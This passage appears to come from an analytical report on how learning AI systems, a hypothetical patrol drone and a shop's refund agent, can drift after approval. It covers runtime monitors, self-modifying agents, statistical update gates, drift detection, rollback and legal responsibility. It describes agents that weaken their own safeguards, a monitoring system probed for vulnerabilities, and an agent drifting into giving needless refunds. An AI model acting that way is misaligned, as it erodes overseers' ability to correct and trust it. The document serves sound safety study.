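The boundary of a patrol area works much like the rover's wall. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. If it flies straight at the boundary, it needs 30²/5 = 180 metres to turn away. If the monitor checks twice a second, the drone can fly 15 metres between checks, so the monitor should take over at 195 metres. This works however the recogniser has changed, because the monitor uses only position and speed.

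But if the designers assumed calm air, a tailwind of 10 metres per second would stretch the turn to about 284 metres and push the drone roughly 100 metres over the boundary. The monitor also needs reliable position data. Hobbs and colleagues warn that Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation unit failed, so engineers gave the system checks on its inputs. An enemy could also move the drone's patrol area by feeding it false satellite signals, without touching its software.

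A clock can enforce the permitted hours if it blocks the release of any munition that would land after those hours end. A counter or a smaller load of munitions can enforce the limit on attacks. These limits cap the harm but do not prevent it. If the drone is allowed two attacks per sortie, it could still attack 200 farm trailers in 100 sorties.

People may also remove a limit that gets in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A drone's crew might likewise ask for a wider boundary if the monitor kept ending useful patrols.

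### Why a monitor can't guarantee that civilians are safe

A rule against striking civilians looks easier to enforce in one respect, because the fallback is not to fire, and that option is almost always available until the drone releases its weapon. Knowing when to use the fallback is harder. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the system's full state, which is reasonable for a rover's speed. But no instrument on the drone measures whether a trailer belongs to a farmer, so the monitor would need a recogniser too.

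If the monitor uses the drone's current recogniser, it will share whatever errors the recogniser has learned. The army could instead require the originally approved recogniser to agree to every attack. If A(θ) now covers every image that version θ would attack, not just test images, the drone then attacks only

A(θ′) ∩ A(θ₀) ⊆ A(θ₀)

This limit survives learning, because no later version θ′ can attack anything that the approved version θ₀ would have spared. But like the literal version of Boothby's one-way rule, it stops the drone from ever adding a target and keeps the approved version's mistakes.

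A weaker veto, which blocks only what the approved recogniser identifies as civilian, would allow new targets but could still miss covered trailers.

Better verification of the fallback doesn't solve this. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In their simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, a computer can predict a collision from the aircraft's positions, and the drone has no comparable measurement for civilians.

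### Requiring a proof before each change

Run-time limits also depend on the learning part being unable to alter the monitor. An agent that edits its own code might be able to alter it, so its designers could restrict which edits the agent can make. The strictest version of this idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility.

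Such proofs are rarely available because they need a mathematical description of the machine, its surroundings and its goal. To prove that a new recogniser was better, the drone would need a description of everything that might drive through the district and how it would look on camera. Some real improvements may also be unprovable, since Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

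A valid proof also protects only what the utility function includes. If the drone's utility function counts destroyed trucks but not dead farmers, the drone could prove that a change is an improvement and become more dangerous by making it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an ideal agent won't modify itself if it takes the effects of modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. But the result assumes that the agent knows those effects, and it offers little protection if the original utility function is bad.

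### Replacing proof with testing

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and replaces it with experiments. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it change its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Later systems give agents more freedom. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, which leaves no natural pause for a person to approve the change.

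Testing makes self-improvement practical, but an agent that tests many versions and keeps the best may be selecting a lucky one. If 100 versions each have an even chance of solving each of 100 problems, the best will typically solve about 62. The agent will record a 12-point improvement over the expected score of 50, although nothing has improved. Testing on new problems would expose the mistake, but reusing the old ones might not.

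### When self-improvement destroys the ability to learn

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent can change itself without losing a standard guarantee from learning theory. The guarantee is that a learner with enough examples will very probably predict almost as well as the best predictor available to it, whatever kind of examples it is given.

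The guarantee depends on capacity, measured by VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For instance, a predictor might divide points on a line into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence that the predictor will label the next one correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever its score improves can keep fitting its past examples better without learning anything about new ones.

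Let G be the set of all predictors the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if and only if some finite number K satisfies

VC(G) ≤ K

The condition applies to the whole set of families, because many small ones can add up to an unlimited one. In the paper's model, the agent makes a change only after proving that it immediately raises utility, but these changes can together destroy the guarantee. The paper calls this conflict the utility–learning tension. Its constructed example of such a collapse uses an agent rewarded directly for greater capacity, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary agents would fail this way.

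They propose two gates for each change. The new version must stay inside a family whose capacity is at most K, which the designers fix in advance. It must also reduce the error on separate validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the real improvement they require and ε allows for chance. With n validation examples and an accepted failure probability of δ, ε is roughly

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

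With K = 100, δ = 5% and 10,000 examples, ε is about 10 percentage points if the unstated constant is 1. A change would then have to cut the measured error by more than 20 points. With a million examples, the required cut would be a little over 2 points. The gates also limit the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, cannot fall below 10%, and must fall by at least 2 points each time, the agent can make at most ten changes.

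The theorem leaves out much of what an approver cares about. It assumes that examples come independently from a fixed distribution, but an enemy deliberately changes what the drone sees. The main results cover changes to one part of the agent at a time. An agent with growing notes and new tools needs a measure of the capacity of several changing parts together, and Wang and colleagues say that practical ways to measure this remain an open problem.

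The guarantee also covers only average error, so it doesn't rule out harm to particular people. A recogniser with a fixed number of parameters normally has the finite capacity the theorem requires, so the drone could meet that condition and still learn to attack covered trailers. If covered trailers appear in one image in 1,000, getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, and a larger improvement on trucks would hide the increase.

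Both gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or putting another gate over it, but they acknowledge that the last option raises the same question about the added gate. Some research is moving towards more editable systems. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which people had designed and fixed in the original Darwin Gödel Machine. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that unrestricted self-edits could eventually leave an agent unable to learn properly from people's corrections. Restoring an earlier version would then be safer than giving more feedback, provided that someone had kept one.

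### Who approves changes to the safeguard

A fixed safeguard can become outdated, so some researchers let safeguards learn too. Yang and colleagues' EVOLVE system writes and merges its own safety-check programs. In one run, its library grew from 21 programs to 84, so approval of the original library would not have covered most of the final one.

No person approves a new program before EVOLVE uses it. A language model writes the program, and the same model, with different instructions, audits it for faulty logic and ten kinds of security flaw. EVOLVE discards a program that still fails after three rounds of repair. People took part only in studies of how well the method worked. They inspected 360 programs after repair and found flaws in 26, including six that the auditor had judged safe. At a rate of six in 360, a library of 84 programs would contain one or two with flaws the auditor had missed.

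In another check, the model's decisions matched those of human experts 80% to 83% of the time. The audit is useful, but it isn't really independent, because the same model writes the programs and audits them. The model may miss a danger in the audit that it overlooked when writing the program. Secure code can also be a poor safeguard, for example if a merged program no longer blocks something that an older one blocked.

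An approver could adapt Boothby's one-way rule to safeguards. Let D(g) be the set of test actions that safeguard g blocks. The system may replace g with g′ without asking anyone only if

D(g) ⊆ D(g′)

The safeguard could then become stricter automatically, but a person outside the system would have to approve any loosening. Loosening would be needed fairly often, because the harmless actions blocked by mistake would accumulate. If each update wrongly blocked another 1% of the harmless actions still allowed, only about 37% would remain after 100 updates. Someone also has to keep adding test actions that cover new dangers, and neither the agent nor the safeguard should be able to remove test actions.

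### Which limits survive learning

A limit still holds after the system learns if the monitor can measure what matters without relying on the learned component, a safe fallback is available in time, and the learning system can't change the monitor or the fallback. The drone and the online shop's agent each have some limits that meet these conditions and some that don't.

| Limit | What the monitor must know | Does it survive learning? |
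|---|---|---|
| Patrol area and hours | Position, motion, wind and time | Yes, while the sensors and the model are right |
| Number of attacks | A count | Yes, but each attack may still be wrong |
| Distance from mapped buildings | Position and a map | Yes, but not for buildings missing from the map |
| Only targets the approved recogniser would attack | That recogniser's output | Yes, but the drone can't learn new targets |
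| No attacks on civilians | Who or what the target is | No |
| Refunds only for goods recorded as faulty or missing | The order record | Yes, if the agent can't edit the record |
| No misleading advice to customers | The meaning and truth of each answer | No |

An army can sometimes replace a limit that learning would undermine with one that still holds. If surveillance shows that an area has no civilians, confining the drone to that area protects civilians without the drone having to recognise anyone. The boundary will hold whatever the drone learns, but people have to keep checking that the area is still free of civilians, and a farming district rarely stays that way.

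## Whether reviews can catch a harmful change in time

No run-time limit can reliably distinguish a farmer's trailer from a military truck, so people have to test whether the patrol drone has learned to attack trailers. The review must include enough tests to reveal the change and must happen before the change has done much harm.

### How many tests a review needs

Suppose the drone would now attack 5% of covered trailers. A reviewer who shows it ten images of covered trailers will see no mistake about 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. For an error rate p, a reviewer needs n tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, where n solves the earlier equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The table shows n for one drone and for a fleet in which each drone has learned something different.

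| Error rate | Tests for one drone | Tests for 200 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 |

Testing each of 200 drones on 299 images takes 59,800 tests, which a computer can run in about ten minutes at 100 images a second. Drones in similar districts can share the same images, but each valley needs images of what is there. Field trials are much harder to scale up, because nobody can fly 299 test sorties with each of the 200 drones.

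The shop manager's 300 scripted complaints are just enough to reveal a fault that affects 1% of all complaints. But if the fault affects only customers with late parcels, and ten of the complaints are about late parcels, only those ten can reveal it.

One error doesn't prove that a system has got worse, since the approved version may have made the same mistake. Testers need about 2,300 images for each version to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 1% by the usual statistical standards, if they test each version on a separate sample.

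Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces this work by running both versions on the same cases. If they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't contribute to a difference in their error rates. If Δ is the change in the error rate and ρ (rho) is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, then

|Δ| ≤ ρ

If the old and new versions disagree on 0.5% of images, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.5 percentage points, and no one has to label an image to know this. When they disagree more often, people label only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's trials, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Updates that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

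The army could use this method on each day's footage and show analysts only the vehicles that the old and new recognisers classify differently. It should check the disagreements by type of vehicle, because the recognisers could disagree on few vehicles overall but on every covered trailer. The method suits the shop's agent less well. The method can compare decisions to give or refuse a refund, but Balachandran's guarantees don't cover open-ended answers that someone has to judge for quality.

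### Small losses that add up

As with medical devices, small permitted losses can add up if reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. Ten losses of one percentage point take a system from 95% accuracy to 85%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when trials only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the previous one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. Each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved. When reviewers compared each update with the latest approved version, sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to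 about 72%. When they compared each update with the original version, both stayed at about 78%.

Comparing each update with the original version works because the permitted loss does not reset after each approval. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to let developers set a total budget for losses across all updates.

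Comparing updates only with the original version can set too low a standard, though. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software started at 70% and improved for a while, then its updates alternated between better and worse. Reviewers who compared updates only with the original approved more than 40 versions and ended with one at 75%. Those who compared each update with all previously approved versions ended at 80%. A drone's reviewers could use the second rule to keep it from losing its ability to recognise trucks under camouflage netting.

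Even this stricter rule failed when the better version kept changing with conditions. Accuracy then averaged 69%, compared with 71% for software that never changed, because bad updates looked good when tested. An enemy who keeps changing disguises could create the same problem. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts analyze the software thoroughly every couple of years and let automatic tests approve updates in between. A drone that learns every night would need expert analysis much more often.

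### More approvals, more chances to be wrong

Each test also gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. If tests wrongly pass 5% of bad updates, the chance of approving at least one is about 40% after ten bad updates and reaches 95% after 59.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, fix the total risk for the system's lifetime, δ (delta), and make each test stricter than the one before. In slightly simplified form, the risk allowed for update number r is

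δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

These amounts never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Suppose an army wants at most a 5% chance of ever approving a drone that attacks more than 1% of trailers, and it rejects any version that makes a mistake in the test. It needs about 350 images of trailers on the first night and about 1,260 on the hundredth. The army should use new images each night so that updates can't become fitted to the old ones, and over 100 nights it would need about 107,000.

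Sun and colleagues avoided this expense by simulating their test data. They worked with AI analysts, programs that examine data and reach a decision. One analyst decided whether a drug product was equivalent to a reference product, and was supposed to approve a non-equivalent product no more than 5% of the time. Without checks on its updates, that rate reached 9.8%. The new method kept it at or below 4.5%, and the analyst's ability to recognise equivalent products was 82% of what an ideal choice of updates would have given. Reusing a fixed set of test cases let a bad version through in 20% of runs.

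The guarantee applies only to the kinds of data the testers simulated. It also requires the analyst's memory to stay frozen between approvals. Under this rule, the shop's agent could still write notes, but it could not use them until a version that included them was approved.

Agents that revise themselves often use a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises a test score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule with agents that edited their own instructions and took the same 40-question maths test each time. In runs with one real improvement available, 30% to 42% of the changes the agents kept did not help, and 10% to 33% did harm.

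ZayxShawn's alternative works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the tester ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The stake grows by half when only the new version is right and shrinks by half when only the old one is. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or a longer run with some losses. If the change is useless, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks the results.

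In the same runs, this test accepted only the real improvement. But the 5% limit applies to each change separately, so the risk still grows with the number of changes. The test also measures only what the questions cover, and a change that makes an agent better at maths could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Sudden and gradual drift

Drift can be sudden, as when the simulated service agent's safety collapsed near round 60, or gradual. A large, sudden change is easy to detect, so the main concern is how soon the next review happens. If the shop's agent abruptly starts giving needless refunds in half of its 400 daily conversations, a review with ten suitable test complaints will miss the change about once in 1,000 times. But if the manager reviews the agent monthly, it will run for an average of about 15 days before the next review and give about 3,000 needless refunds.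 With weekly reviews, it will give about 700 on average.

Detecting gradual drift requires larger tests. If the share of needless refunds instead rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, it will be 0.7% after a week, and a set of 59 tests will miss the problem about two-thirds of the time. By day 50 the share will be 5%, and the agent will have given about 500 needless refunds. The manager could pool the results of several small reviews to get a larger test.

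### Alarms between reviews

A drift detector is a program that monitors a system between reviews and raises an alarm when its results or inputs seem to have changed. One well-known method, CUSUM, keeps a running total. To detect a rise in errors from 1% to 5%, it adds about 1.61 for each error and subtracts about 0.04 for each correct answer, but the total never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

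A higher threshold h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. According to *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), the average time between false alarms is at least roughly eʰ, while the delay grows in proportion to h. If the manager raises h from 5 to 10, the minimum average gap between false alarms grows from about 150 checked conversations to about 22,000, while the delay doubles from roughly 120 conversations to 240. These figures assume that the manager knows the error rates before and after the change, which is rarely true.

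Detectors perform much worse when changes are gradual. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) reports one test with gradual changes in which a method called ADWIN took about 520 examples to detect a change, raised a false alarm about every 9,700 examples, and missed 40% of the changes. Another method, DDM, raised a false alarm only about every 238,000 examples, but it took about 2,700 examples to detect a change and missed 70% of the changes.

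DDM gave a false alarm about every 1,400 examples when it monitored a different prediction model. An army therefore can't assume that a detector tuned to the approved recogniser will work equally well after the recogniser has learned. Iovine and colleagues' main comparison tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, and none was best on every measure.

These detectors need data on which answers were wrong. Others avoid this by comparing new inputs with old ones, but they can be unreliable too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days on which nothing had changed. With 50 records a day, one common detector raised a false alarm every day. With 200 records a day, it did so on fewer than two of the 30 days on average. Another detector rarely raised false alarms but almost never detected the changes that Singh introduced in a separate test. Engineers who get false alarms every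 day will probably start to ignore them.

A detector of this kind would also miss much of what an agent learns, because the agent can start answering the same customer questions differently without any change in its inputs.

Checking the answers is harder, because reliable information about errors may arrive late or not at all. The shop's customers like needless refunds, so a detector that counts low ratings as errors would record the agent's bad habit as an improvement. The drone's crew may never learn who owned a vehicle their drone destroyed. Kwik describes a hypothetical language-model adviser that helps officers analyse targets. The officers write to it in an urgent tone, and it starts to favour speed over accuracy. They don't learn that many of the approved targets were civilian until an outside organisation publishes a report a month later. An army that used such an adviser should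 investigate a sample of strikes itself, without waiting for complaints.

### What rollback can restore

Once someone has found a harmful change, the quickest remedy is often to roll back to an earlier version. The army can restore a recogniser exactly if it has saved the parameters. An agent has more parts to save. Sun and colleagues define a version as everything that can change a decision, including the model and its settings, the instructions, the tools, the workflow and the code. The shop would also need a dated copy of the notes file. If its supplier has withdrawn the old model, restoring the notes may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

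The saved copies must go back to before the fault appeared. If the army keeps nightly versions for 30 days and discovers a fault that is 45 days old, every copy will have the fault. With 100 saved versions, engineers can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat. They can find the night the fault appeared in about seven rounds, provided it never went away. They need enough images in each round to detect the fault reliably.

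Rollback also removes useful learning. If the fault appeared on night 40 and the army discovers it on night 100, restoring the version from night 39 discards everything the drone has learned since, perhaps including how to recognise a new disguise. The shop's choice is easier because the manager can delete the harmful notes and keep the one about a deaf customer who prefers email. But later notes may repeat the same bad lesson in different words, so the manager should test the agent again after deleting the harmful ones.

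*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to drift in an agent's behaviour. The tool might help the manager find the notes to delete. However, it mainly targets memories planted by attackers, and a misleading note about real customers may be harder to identify.

Rollback can't undo what the system has already done. The shop could ask customers to return needless refunds, but few would, and nobody can reverse an attack on a farmer. Rollback also doesn't help if the earlier version had the same flaw. Kwik's adviser had always been able to respond to urgency in this way, and nobody had noticed, so Kwik thinks it would be reasonable to withdraw its legal approval altogether.

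### What outside assessors can see

Continuous monitoring could help people notice problems sooner, but there is little agreement on how to do it. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) later reported that there were no trusted standards for monitoring methods and that experts had not settled how often to monitor. One workshop participant asked whether, after harm occurs, there is "some way to backtrack".

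The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test. It recommends that testing continue throughout a system's life, including after fielding.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

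This access allows outsiders to find problems that a company's own staff have missed. But the assessments mostly cover a model or a fixed period, not the history of a particular agent. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model. Such a review could remain correct about the model but miss what one agent has learned, because an agent's notes can change while its model version stays the same.

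Assessors inside a company could inspect its own agents' memories if the company gave them access. Inspecting the memories of agents that customers run would be much harder. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its notes on the user's computer and may run on another company's model. Rao and colleagues found that developers and providers often have only partial information about how people use their models. Privacy law can also prevent companies from sharing activity logs that contain personal data.

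## Who answers for what a system learned after approval

Even careful reviews can miss a harmful change. If the patrol drone learns to attack covered trailers and kills a farmer before anyone notices the change, his family will want to know who is responsible. It could be the drone's maker, the analysts who marked its footage, the commander who sent it out or the official who approved an earlier version, though some philosophers argue that none of them is responsible.

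### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between different actions.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.
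3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings that the maker cannot foresee. No manual can describe its behaviour in advance, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for the result, and nor does anyone else.

Matthias illustrates the ordinary case with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle as intended is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. He also imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars.

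Makers can often predict more than this argument implies. They can use tests to estimate how often a machine will make mistakes, even though they may not know which ones. Matthias rejects this answer because knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their best does not guarantee that a particular elevator will. But people regularly answer for risks that they can only estimate. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict whether a child will run out, but is still to blame if they hit one.

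Matthias also argues that society needs machines that learn during operation, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration, but the drone does not need to learn this way. An army can freeze its recogniser and install updates, as Ukraine's developers do, so an army that lets its drones retrain themselves has chosen the less predictable option. Even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning.

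### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. In Sparrow's view, a war can be just only if someone can answer for the people killed in it, because an army that cannot name anyone treats its enemies like vermin. The article imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers who might be to blame:

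- The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Once it learns from experience, its choices may also owe as much to that experience as to their work.
- The commander accepts a risk by sending the aircraft out, as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land in the wrong place. But the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
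- The aircraft itself is not a suitable object of punishment, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias wants society to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

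The patrol drone does not fit this argument well, because it mistakes a trailer for a truck, while the imagined aircraft has reasons for its attack, such as revenge or the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. The drone's commander could be responsible in the same way as an artillery officer, provided that the commander has a reasonable idea of how often the drone makes mistakes. But the drone's test results go out of date overnight, so the commander can't rely on them the way an artillery officer relies on tables of how widely shells scatter.

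### Responsibility for releasing something unpredictable

People who doubt that there is a responsibility gap can reply that people answer for knowingly releasing something unpredictable, even if they don't control what it does next. In many countries, even a careful keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for injuries it causes. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two moral examples. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

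Suppose an army has 200 drones, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance each night of learning something that makes it attack civilians. Over 100 nights, the army should expect about two dangerous drones (200 × 100 / 10,000). Whoever approves the fleet can know that some drones will probably become dangerous, even though nobody can predict which ones or what they will learn. That person chose to accept the risk to civilians, even without choosing to kill any particular one.

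This reply is weaker if nobody could have foreseen the change, so its strength depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. A competent engineer would expect the drone to learn some misleading sign of a target, even if nobody predicted that the sign would be tarpaulins. An army that took no precautions cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know which sign the drone would learn.

Now suppose the army tested each version against every danger its experts could think of, and the drone still killed someone because it had learned something none of them had imagined. The people who released it would owe the victim's family an explanation and probably compensation. But it would be hard to blame them if the remaining risk was reasonable. Matthias describes a comparable accident that involves no learning, in which a technician steering a rover by radio loses it in a Martian sandstorm.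 Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons when this is typical of the deaths they cause. Whether his objection applies to the drone is therefore partly a factual question about how many of its wrongful attacks result from lessons that nobody could have foreseen, and how many from somebody's failure to run tests they should have run.

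Command responsibility covers some of what happens after approval. Under international criminal law, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their forces commit if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against them. This duty lasts as long as they are in command, so an earlier legal review of a weapon does not end it. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) describes Peter Margulies's proposal to treat an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate. The weapon would have to trigger human review in riskier places, such as civilian towns, and people would have to be able to override it at any time.

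A drone is an unusual subordinate because it cannot have the guilty mind that a crime requires. But a commander who hears that a drone has attacked a trailer and sends it out again the next day has made a new decision, and can be held responsible for it. Hua cites a 1998 war crimes judgment that limited a commander's duty to measures within the commander's power. Command responsibility may therefore cover the second farmer's death, but not the first if the commander had no reason to suspect anything beforehand.

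### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that responsibility gaps can occur, and they set out what designers and users would have to do to avoid them. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

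Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Control does not guarantee good behaviour, because a commander may be fully in control of a weapon while knowingly using it for an unlawful attack.

Checking tracking requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different. The drone should identify a vehicle as military if it is military, and only then. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The drone makes the same kind of mistake when it treats a tarpaulin near a tree line as a sign of a military truck.

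Learning can improve tracking in one respect and damage it in another. In the earlier example, a month of learning raised the drone's success rate on military trucks from 70% to 85% but lowered it on covered trailers from 99% to 80%. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the required reliability vary by purpose, but few people would accept a weapon that attacked a fifth of the covered trailers it encountered.

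Tracing has weakened too, because nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility it requires. The approver understood the first version reasonably well through its test scores, but those scores are now out of date. The analysts know how they marked the footage but not what the drone learned from it, and the commander may assume that the old scores still apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and the commanders who do feel responsible overestimate what it can do.

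The online shop's agent met both conditions when the manager approved it, because it followed the refund policy and the manager knew how it worked. After 100 conversations, it no longer meets the tracking condition. It still responds to human reasons, but these are now the customers' reasons for wanting money, and the shop's policy has less influence on its decisions.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. It requires only that someone be in a position to understand the system, and the manager could easily read the agent's eighty notes but hasn't. The agent passes on that interpretation, which seems too generous if the manager doesn't know the notes need reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven probably want more, because they add that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm.

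The two conditions can also conflict. If farmers start buying surplus army trucks, the approver of a frozen drone still understands its recogniser, but the recogniser no longer tracks the difference between military and civilian vehicles. Learning from the analysts' marks might restore tracking, but someone would then have to test the new version to restore tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as pilots should before a flight, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The drone's designers could, for instance, give the commander a short report each morning on what the new version gets wrong.

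### Hua on the duty to protect civilians

Hua doubts that more human control always protects civilians better. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. This means doing what is feasible, and Hua argues it is far from clear that the duty sets any minimum level of human control over a learning weapon. If the weapon protected civilians better without human intervention, the duty might even require armed forces to stop people from overriding the weapon.

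In Hua's example, a weapon plans a strike that would kill ten civilians, and an officer chooses another target that seems more clearly lawful. The article states that this choice kills fewer than ten people, but that must be a slip, because the argument works only if it kills more than ten.

Hua would instead apply Alan Schuller's standard of whether the weapon's compliance with the law of war is reasonably predictable. Hua adds that armies should program the weapon to make compliance as likely as feasible. People would control the weapon mainly while designing and testing it. The tests should include different human operators, because some may trust the machine too much and others may reject a correct decision that looks strange.

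An override can lead to deaths, but this argument is less convincing for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests. Hua relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program got accurate feedback from every game. The drone depends on analysts looking at footage and receives no score showing how many farmers it has killed. A prediction made during testing may also not hold for later versions.

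The duty of constant care also continues throughout an operation, so testing before approval cannot fully satisfy it. An army that relied on Hua's approach would still have to keep checking what the drone had learned.

Hua accepts that part of the responsibility gap is real. If a weapon meets every legal requirement but fails in a way nobody could foresee, there may be nobody to convict, because criminal liability generally extends only to reasonably foreseeable consequences. Hua therefore focuses on preventing such failures, which is sensible but doesn't settle who answers to the farmer's family when one occurs.

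### Who pays when a product keeps learning

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law can make someone pay for harm without blaming them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple, causal kind of control, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge and intention.

The EU has extended strict liability to products that learn. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product. The directive applies to products that enter the market or service from 9 December 2026, and the previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older ones.

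Several provisions deal with change after sale:

- Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.
- Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, and being able to supply updates is enough to give them control.
- A product that someone has substantially modified gets a new ten-year period for claims.

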